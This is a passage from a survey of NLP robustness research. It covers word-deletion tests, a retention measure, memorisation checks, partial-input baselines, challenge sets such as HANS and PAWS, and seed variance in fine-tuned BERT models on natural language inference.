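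Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to treat scrambled text differently. Sinha and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards uncertainty on shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that the model labeled "correctly" fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal MNLI pairs stayed at about 91%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) gave BERT an extra label for invalid input, and the model became highly sensitive to word order. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore results from what the training examples require and doesn't show that the model can't represent order.

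Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole word classes from MNLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. Removing nouns lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.7% to 69.8%, a drop of 13.9 points. Removing adverbs lowered it by 11.3 points, although MNLI has about 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. With only nouns and verbs left, accuracy was 52.9%. Small words such as "not", "all" and "some" evidently carry much of the information about the label.

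Talman and colleagues find BERT's success surprising because many of the remaining fragments make almost no sense. But deleting words doesn't always remove what a person needs to label a pair. For example, BERT correctly labelled "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" as a contradiction, and a careful reader could do the same without knowing what the sentences are about. High accuracy without nouns can therefore come partly from valid inference over the words that remain.

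The result also depends on the task. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) repeated the deletions on eight GLUE tasks with the smaller RoBERTa. Without nouns, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%. This small drop is not a sign of a fault, since "awful" expresses a negative judgement with or without the noun. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64.1 to 17.8, where 0 is uninformed guessing.

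RoBERTa might also have filled in the missing words, since it was pre-trained to do that. Talman and colleagues tested this on a paraphrase dataset. RoBERTa could restore a missing noun in 34.1% of cases when the rest of the sentence was intact, and in 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. Guessing may therefore account for part of the accuracy that remains.

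### The retention measure

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to these tests in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with eight large language models and four fine-tuned BERT-type models. They used 19 perturbations, including deletions, shuffles and removal of the premise, but ran only some of them on the models they accessed through a provider. The large language models were not fine-tuned on NLI and were given an instruction instead.

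Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare systems that start from different levels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculate the share of its above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (s_perturbed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact input, s_perturbed the score on altered input, and c the score expected by chance. R is 100 if the score stays the same and 0 if it drops to chance. For the smaller RoBERTa on MNLI, s_clean is 87.8% and c is 33.3%, a difference of 54.5 points. With nouns removed, R is 72, so RoBERTa still scores 0.72 × 54.5 = 39.2 points above chance, an accuracy of about 72.6%.

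The table gives accuracy on intact input and R with nouns removed. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds, and the RoBERTa results for ANLI come from the larger version of that model.

| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
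| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all retain between 36% and 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models differ in size but had the same training data, and they retain almost the same share on MNLI.

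For most of the language models, R includes a correction for bias towards one answer. Damaged input tends to cause this bias, which lowers accuracy even if the model's probabilities still contain information about the label. DeepSeek, for example, gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. The correction subtracts each answer's average score over all pairs, then selects the answer with the highest result. This raises DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. Mistral's answer scores were unavailable, so its R of 36, the lowest in the range, is uncorrected and may be an underestimate.

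The exception is Grok 4.7, which generates reasoning before its answer and retains nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this is one model, tested on only the first 400 items of each task and again without the correction. They leave open whether reasoning models in general lack the contrast between the two tasks.

Part of the contrast may come from the role of nouns rather than from artifacts. A first-round ANLI pair contains about 28 nouns, while an MNLI pair contains about eight. Removing verbs produces a much smaller gap, with GPT-4o retaining 71% on MNLI and 64% on ANLI. ANLI scores are also closer to chance, so R is less precise there. For RoBERTa, one point of accuracy changes R by 4.4 on ANLI but by only 1.8 on MNLI.

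### Memorisation or heuristics

Large language models may have seen MNLI during pre-training, and could then recognise a pair even without its nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to restore it. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen succeeded for 29% of MNLI items and 27% to 34% of ANLI items.
- They measured how probable the models found the least expected words of each item, since unusually high values can indicate earlier exposure. For the larger OLMo, the first two ANLI rounds had the highest values. Qwen showed no such pattern.
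- They searched OLMo's public pre-training data for exact 13-word sequences. These turned up for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses were rarely there for either dataset.

MNLI looks no more familiar to the models than ANLI on any of the three checks, although the models are much more robust on MNLI. The ANLI matches probably come from the Wikipedia articles that supplied its premises. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises were in the pre-training data with the other items. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The search covered the data of an earlier OLMo version and could not detect paraphrased copies, so it doesn't rule out memorisation.

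Evidence for heuristics comes from dividing MNLI into easy and hard items again, with a new hypothesis-only classifier. Without nouns, the larger OLMo lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "no", "not" and "never", it lost more on easy items. One would expect this reversal if the small words had provided the cues. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, but the other models did not show it consistently. GPT-4o, for example, lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones without nouns.

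The most direct test used 368 new items that no model could have seen. Most have premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for these premises, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the study kept only the items where their labels matched the intended ones. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from old and new versions of articles.

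Without nouns, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items without cues (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs, all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the items without cues (62% to 74%). Memorisation cannot explain this reversal, and neither can a difference between Wikipedia and MNLI's genres, because both sets of items have the same kind of premise.

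However, the new items exaggerate the cues. An MNLI hypothesis-only classifier labels 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly but only 54.3% of MNLI itself. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked well on another's. The tested models may therefore have already been exposed to some of the writing habits in the new items. Most items also had only one annotator, and hypotheses without cues were longer.

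Hypothesis cues do not fully explain the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Without the premise, GPT-4o retained 26% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, and two other models also retained more on ANLI. One possible reason is that models learned some of the facts in ANLI's hypotheses from their pretraining data. Background knowledge does matter in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no usable cues in its yes/no questions, but five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence.

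They conclude that robustness on MNLI reflects heuristics rather than memorisation, and that it is evidence about the benchmark more than about the model. All eight language models scored at least 93% on intact items without cues, so the models could evidently draw those inferences from complete sentences, however they handled the fragments.

### From the dataset to the model

A hypothesis-only classifier is a different model from one trained on complete pairs. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, its success shows that a cue exists but not that other models use it. Giving only the hypothesis to a model trained on complete pairs doesn't show whether that model uses the cue either, because its answer may just be a reaction to unfamiliar input. A better test is to give that model two complete sentences but change the premise.

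In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained the smaller RoBERTa model on SNLI, where it scored 70% without the premise and 91% with it. They then took 300 pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly from either the hypothesis alone or an unordered collection of short phrases, and rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis described her riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

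RoBERTa correctly labeled 73% of the rewritten pairs on average, even though the cues in the hypothesis were unchanged and now pointed to the wrong label. A model based on short phrases scored 16%. RoBERTa's accuracy was highest when contradictions became entailments (90%) and lowest when neutral pairs became entailments (42%).

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing the premise with a random one from the same dataset. In MNLI, this almost always makes neutral the correct label. They counted how often a model's prediction changed from entailment or contradiction. The rate was 46.9% to 81.8% for models fine-tuned on MNLI, and 97% to 100% for those fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker cues. The test doesn't work on SNLI, because two random captions often mention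 "a man", and readers assume he is the same person.

Srikanth and Rudinger stress that their model used the premise, while Elazar and colleagues stress that models trained on MNLI often fail to. Their results are much more similar than these conclusions suggest. When the correct label became neutral, the smaller RoBERTa correctly changed its answer on 76% to 78% of Srikanth and Rudinger's pairs. The same kind of model abandoned its answer on 73.4% of Elazar and colleagues' pairs. In both studies the premise usually decided the answer, but the "they don't" in Srikanth and Rudinger's title is too strong, because in about a quarter of cases the premise failed to overturn a label the model had given or the hypothesis suggested.

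Strong cues in a dataset are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Models can score highly on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 using only part of the input. But when Elazar and colleagues replaced part of the input, models trained on the full input changed their answers in at least 97% of cases. Inattention is also easy to correct on MNLI. Adding mismatched pairs labelled neutral to the training data raised T5-large's rate of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7%, without reducing its accuracy on normal pairs.

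A dataset can contain spurious cues even when a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by inserting one code word into the premise and another into the hypothesis. Neither word identifies the label alone, but together they always do. A classifier that sees only one sentence can't use the code, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. Word overlap is similar because a model can detect it only by comparing the sentences. A model that relies on overlap could also pass Elazar and colleagues' test almost perfectly, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

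## Challenge sets built to make heuristics fail

Researchers build a challenge set by choosing a heuristic in advance and constructing examples on which it gives the wrong label. To catch a model that relies on word overlap, for example, they use sentence pairs whose words match but whose meanings differ. The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

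### The three heuristics in HANS

HANS targets three rules that a model could pick up from MNLI:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails every unbroken string of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
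- Constituent: a premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Every clause in the premise is an unbroken string of its words, and any such string contains only words from the premise. The constituent heuristic is therefore a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. HANS classifies each sentence pair under the narrowest heuristic that applies to it.

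McCoy and colleagues expected models to adopt these rules because MNLI's training pairs mostly agree with them. The counts nest in the same way as the heuristics:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 counterexamples may not keep a model from learning the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second heuristic, which assigns "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. The other 128 are pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

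The table also shows that the strict overlap heuristic applies to only 2,419 pairs, or 0.6% of MNLI's training data, so it can't explain much of a model's accuracy on MNLI. If a model does use it, it is probably part of a looser tendency to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

### How McCoy and colleagues made the pairs

Each heuristic has ten templates, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in total. One template puts a noun phrase between the subject and its verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is paired with "The actor ran".

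Templates let McCoy and colleagues rule out two other explanations for a model's answers. First, a model could reject an implausible hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without using the premise, so they chose nouns that make plausible subjects and objects for the verbs. Second, a model might not have learned a verb's grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only recognise this if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each of the relevant constructions.

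HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. Given "The judge helped the actor", the sentence "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because each may have helped the other, or a contradiction, because a reader would normally assume the help went one way. McCoy and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

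The set is less varied than its number of pairs suggests. A thousand pairs from one template test nearly the same thing, and McCoy and colleagues count only 114 categories even when they separate every variation of a template and every key word. Some of the sentences are also very unusual, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who were paid in the office danced.

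### What BERT got right and wrong

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent on pairs where the heuristics give the right label, but 16%, 4% and 16% on pairs where they give the wrong one. These six scores average 55%, which on its own would suggest that the model did only slightly better than guessing. The table shows the 15 constructions where the correct label is non-entailment.

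| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
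| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
| | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
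| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
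| | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |

Three older models did even worse on most of these pairs, and none averaged more than 11% on any heuristic. In August 2026, *UNMASK* reported a similar result for the smaller BERT, again fine-tuned on MNLI, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the non-entailed overlap pairs it scored 9.5%, give or take 9.8 points. That range fits the large differences between training runs that McCoy, Min and Linzen found.

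People also find the pairs hard, but in a different way. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 others who got simple control questions wrong. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues contrast the 76% with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured on MNLI. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, since the 92% is based on majority votes, which cancel out many individual mistakes.

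People can misread some of these constructions too. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier experiment said that Jerry had played the violin. But the heuristics probably don't explain the crowd workers' errors, because the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), whereas BERT made nearly all its errors on non-entailed pairs.

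### Why a score below chance says more than a score at chance

The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", so a model that uses the overlap heuristic predicts "entailment". A model that performs inference predicts "non-entailment", because in the premise the judge paid the actor. If the premise is instead "The judge was paid by the actor", both models predict "entailment", so that pair can't distinguish them.

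On many pairs like the first one, the heuristic scores 0%, inference scores 100%, and a coin flip scores about 50%. A model could score near 50% for many reasons, such as guessing, being confused by the sentences, or applying a valid rule half the time. A score near 0% rules out guessing, because a coin flip would get at most one of 20 pairs right only about once in 50,000 attempts. The model must be responding consistently to something in the pairs, in the direction the heuristic predicted.

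Merging the labels makes BERT's low scores more striking. A model that picked one of MNLI's three labels at random would be right on two thirds of the non-entailed pairs, since both neutral and contradiction count as correct.

A model that always answered "entailment" would also score 0% on these pairs. But BERT scores 84% on MNLI, which it couldn't do by always giving that answer, so something about the HANS pairs must lead it to answer "entailment".

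### Agreement with a heuristic is not proof of its use

BERT's results don't fit a pure overlap rule either, because such a rule would answer "entailment" to every pair in HANS. On pairs like the premise "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and the hypothesis "The secretaries saw the actors", BERT correctly answered "entailment" only 77% of the time. It gave that answer 61% of the time on the non-entailed conjunctions in the table, so it was somewhat sensitive to who saw whom. With passives, it answered "entailment" to practically every pair, whether or not that was correct.

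The word that introduces a clause also affected BERT's answers. BERT always accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran", but it accepted "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran" only half the time. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) reports that Ross and Pavlick found a similar effect for verbs. Their BERT model, trained on MNLI, was sensitive to whether a verb implies that the clause after it is true, as "know" does and "believe" does not, so it was not simply accepting every clause of the premise.

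Another oddity is that BERT did better on the constituent pairs than on the subsequence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the particular subsequence constructions may just be harder, or that BERT may have a general rule with exceptions for some clauses.

Other rules could produce the same errors. A model might compare the overall topic of the two sentences, or answer "entailment" by default unless it finds a word that clashes with the premise. Results on HANS can't distinguish these rules from the overlap heuristic, since every hypothesis in it uses only words from the premise. To show that overlap causes the answer, a researcher would have to test whether the answer changes when the overlap changes but the relation between the sentences stays the same. Unfamiliar grammar is another possible cause of the errors, as the earlier comparison by Joshi and colleagues suggests.

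The case is clearer for DA, one of the older models, because its design gives it no access to word order, so for this model all three heuristics depend only on which words occur. Its HANS score alone would not have been enough to show this. Accordingly, McCoy and colleagues mostly describe the models' behaviour as "consistent with" the heuristics.

There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond the HANS templates. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on comparisons that Dasgupta and others had written. For example, "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" doesn't entail the reverse. BERT scored 100% on the entailed pairs and 26% to 28% on the others, but these sentences were also artificial, and many were implausible.

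### Word swaps in real questions

*PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) avoided hand-written templates by starting from real sentences. It has the same task as QQP, the Quora dataset. Very few QQP pairs have the same words but different meanings, so training on QQP does little to make a model use word order.

The method labels each word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective or place name. It then rearranges words of the same type, using a language model to find a fluent result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of the sentences yielded an acceptable candidate. Annotators corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

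Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so to get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues also had a program translate Wikipedia sentences into German and back. This often changes the word order but keeps the meaning, and about 95% of the resulting pairs were paraphrases. The complete dataset has 108,463 pairs, 12,665 of them from Quora.

The smaller BERT scored 90.5% on QQP after training on it, but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. Only 31.3% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that always answered "paraphrase", which would score about 31%. Making BERT less ready to answer "paraphrase" would not have helped much, because it was also poor at ranking paraphrases above other pairs. It scored 35.1 on a measure of that ability, where random ranking scores about 31.

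Zhang and colleagues then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP, while a model that uses only short word sequences went from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. BERT could therefore learn to use word order for this task, but had not learned to from QQP alone. Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI had a similar effect (see the section on controlled training data).

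PAWS is good evidence that the failure on HANS does not depend on odd sentences. The raters found the task easy, needing about 24 seconds per label and agreeing with the majority in 92% of judgements on the Quora pairs. PAWS also has no neutral label, which can be hard to separate from the others. But all its pairs have high overlap, so PAWS, like HANS, cannot prove that overlap causes BERT's answers.

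### Balancing the cues in an argument task

Another design makes a cue uninformative rather than misleading. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a task where the model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two assumptions, called warrants, links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

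The larger BERT reached 77.0% in the best of 20 training runs, less than three points below people without training in the task. But its median was only 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn the task at all. The training set had only 1,210 items.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" is a cue to many of the answers. In 64% of items, exactly one of the two warrants contains it, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. BERT scored up to 71.2% when trained and tested on the warrants without the claim or the reason. It reached 75.0% with only the reason added and 73.2% with only the claim added. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%.

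The addition is not sound, because these are the best scores of separately trained models, whose differences need not add up. The medians don't follow the pattern either, since the median was 67.5% for warrants alone and 57.4% with the reason added. In the test set, choosing the warrant with "not" is right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well. Niven and Kao report that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

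Niven and Kao's balanced test set is stronger evidence. For each item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became correct. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct once and incorrect once, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50.4%, with a best run of 53.3%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

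The drop shows that the original 77% gave no good reason to think BERT understood the arguments, but it is less informative about what BERT did instead. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, Benjamin Heinzerling points out that the balanced set is not "adversarial" in the usual sense, because it doesn't mislead the model into a wrong answer. That is why BERT fell to chance here but far below chance on HANS. A model that picks the same warrant whichever claim it reads scores 50%, and so does a model that guesses. Comparing the two answers within each pair would distinguish these models, because the first never changes its choice and the second changes it about half the time.

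### When is a challenge set fair?

A model may also fail because its training data never contained what the test requires. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, propose a way to check for this. They describe a task as a tree of small functions, each taking as input the results of the functions below it. Their baseline learner is a lookup table that stores each function's output for every input in the training data. The training data are fair if this learner then solves the whole task perfectly.

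They illustrate this with eight logical formulas of the form "A implies B", where B may contain a negation. Training must cover "implies" with all four combinations of true and false, and negation with both truth values. Four of the eight formulas are enough. If "true implies not-true" is not among them, the learner still gets it right by combining two facts from training, that "not-true" is false and that "true implies false" is false.

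Geiger and colleagues used the same principle to make an NLI test that is hard but fair. Its sentences combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation. For example, the premise "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The models trained on 500,000 pairs and were also given the correct relations between the smaller phrases. The lookup learner solved the test perfectly, while four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two networks designed to line up the two sentences phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%.

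These results show that a standard network can fail even when its data are sufficient, which a set such as HANS can't show by itself. But none of the networks was a transformer, and none had any pre-training, so they say little about BERT. (Geiger and others later built MoNLI, a set about negation, which comes up in the section on models' internal states.)

The criterion is difficult to apply to HANS because MNLI doesn't label the relations between phrases, and nobody has a complete list of the functions that English inference requires. The control on verbs ensures that the model was trained on each verb in the relevant construction, but not that it was trained on what follows from that construction. Pre-training makes the criterion even harder to apply. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from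 objects. BERT may therefore have had the grammar for subject-object swaps before fine-tuning, as Min and colleagues' "missed connection" hypothesis holds.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, object that the criterion is too strict. They accept that it is sufficient for fairness but deny that it is necessary, since people easily understand sentences with structures they have never encountered. They also show that a transformer can partly succeed on a test that is unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense. The task was to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, and the test used them as subjects. Accuracy was 0%. It rose to 32% when the training data also included phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects,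 but only to 0.2% when these appeared only as subjects.

HANS is fair by the human standard, since linguists scored 97% on it without practice, but it has not been shown to be fair by the lookup standard. Whether or not it is, BERT did not learn the correct rule for swapped subjects and objects. However, this failure can hardly be attributed to the model if its training data left that rule open.

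### Keeping the heuristics and changing one word

Some researchers suspect that challenge sets differ too much from the training data for a low score to mean much. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) therefore uses a deliberately easy test. It replaces one word that occurs in both sentences of an SNLI or MNLI pair with another of the same word class. For example, "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" entails "A yellow dog is running outdoors", and the entailment still holds if "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences.

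The replacement words came from BERT-type models, which had to give the new word at least as high a probability as the old one in each sentence. In a manual check of 100 variants per test set, 91% of the SNLI variants and 98% to 100% of the MNLI variants were fluent and kept the original inference. The variants also kept the familiar cues, since a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MNLI ones.

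Each original pair had at least 20 variants. Zgreabăn and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got a minimum share of its variants right, then raised that share to find where the resulting score equalled the model's ordinary accuracy on the original pairs. A perfectly consistent model would keep its ordinary accuracy even at 100%. Most of the fine-tuned models matched their ordinary accuracy only at about 50%, as did two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, which were prompted with six examples. The highest values were 58% for a version of the larger BERT and 54% for Llama. Verb replacements were generally harder for the models than noun or adjective replacements.

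Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly, but a matching point of 50% is weak evidence for that. For example, a model might label nine of ten original pairs correctly and get all the variants right for eight pairs, 70% of them for the ninth and 30% for the tenth. Its accuracy on the variants is 90%, the same as on the originals, and the matching point is around 50%, although the model is inconsistent on only two pairs. More generally, the stricter score averaged over all possible minimum shares equals the ordinary accuracy on the variants. For any model that isn't perfectly consistent, the stricter score must therefore start above that accuracy and end below it as the minimum share rises.

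The drop at high thresholds is a better measure, and it was steepest for the two larger models. But the models were nearly as accurate on individual variants as on the originals, and when a model labelled the original correctly, it labelled 97% of the variants correctly.

MERGE also can't separate inference from heuristics the way HANS can. Replacing the same word in both sentences leaves their overlap unchanged, so a model that used only overlap would give every variant the same label as the original, and so would a model that always inferred correctly. Inconsistent labels must therefore come from something else, such as sensitivity to particular words.

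## Repeated training runs with equal test scores

A challenge-set score describes one trained model, and the same training procedure can produce different models. Fine-tuning BERT starts the classifier on top from random weights and presents the training examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so repeating the procedure with a new seed gives a new model.

In the 100-run experiment from the first section, McCoy and colleagues varied only these two things. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights.

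### A hundred copies of BERT

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. Of the 9,815 test pairs, all 100 models labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. If the models had made their mistakes independently, practically no pair would be in either group. Some of the 526 pairs have doubtful labels, while others require counting or background knowledge. For example, no model labelled "The Kal nodded" and "The Kal then shook its head side to side" a contradiction.

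The same models differed widely on HANS. The table compares their accuracy on some constructions where the correct label is non-entailment with the BERT scores from the original HANS study.

| Construction | Original study | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase after the subject ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
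| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Clause after "unless" | 50% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clauses joined by "or" | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

BERT handled neither passives nor "or" correctly in any run. But depending on the seed, a researcher who trained one model could have reported that BERT always confuses subject and object or that it usually tells them apart. Models with the same MNLI score can learn different rules, so a claim about "BERT" based on one run is weak whether the result is good or bad.

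Even the best models had not learned the correct rule, since 66% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the best model on phrases like "behind the manager" must have used sentence structure much of the time, because it rejected 76% of the non-entailed pairs with such phrases and, like every other model, accepted at least 98% of the entailed ones.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights where any small change increases the loss. If several minima fit MNLI equally well, which one a run reaches depends on chance. As remedies, they propose either models with a stronger inductive bias or training data that cover more constructions.

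### Why template scores vary so much

*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* offers another reason for the large spread. In it, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, RoBERTa and several other models ten times each and divided the variance of their accuracy into two parts. Let C_i be 1 if a run labels example i correctly and 0 if not. For N examples,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ_i Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

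Accuracy varies between runs partly because predictions on individual examples change independently and partly because predictions on groups of examples change together. BERT's accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and independent changes alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but independent changes alone would have produced only 0.10. Nearly all the instability on HANS therefore comes from groups of examples that change together, and these groups largely match the HANS templates.

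In the 100-run study, average accuracy on the 1,000 HANS pairs with subject and object swapped was 19%. If results on the pairs varied independently, the standard deviation between runs would be at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, about what one would expect from a test with only five independent questions.

A small change in one tendency, such as how strongly shared words count towards entailment, may therefore move most pairs in a template from one label to the other and produce a difference of 66 points. The scores don't establish McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that their models learned "highly variable representations of syntax", because the models might represent subjects and objects equally well and differ in how much the label depends on them.

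Choosing the best stopping point for each run barely reduces the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to select a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from each run and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same in-distribution score. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

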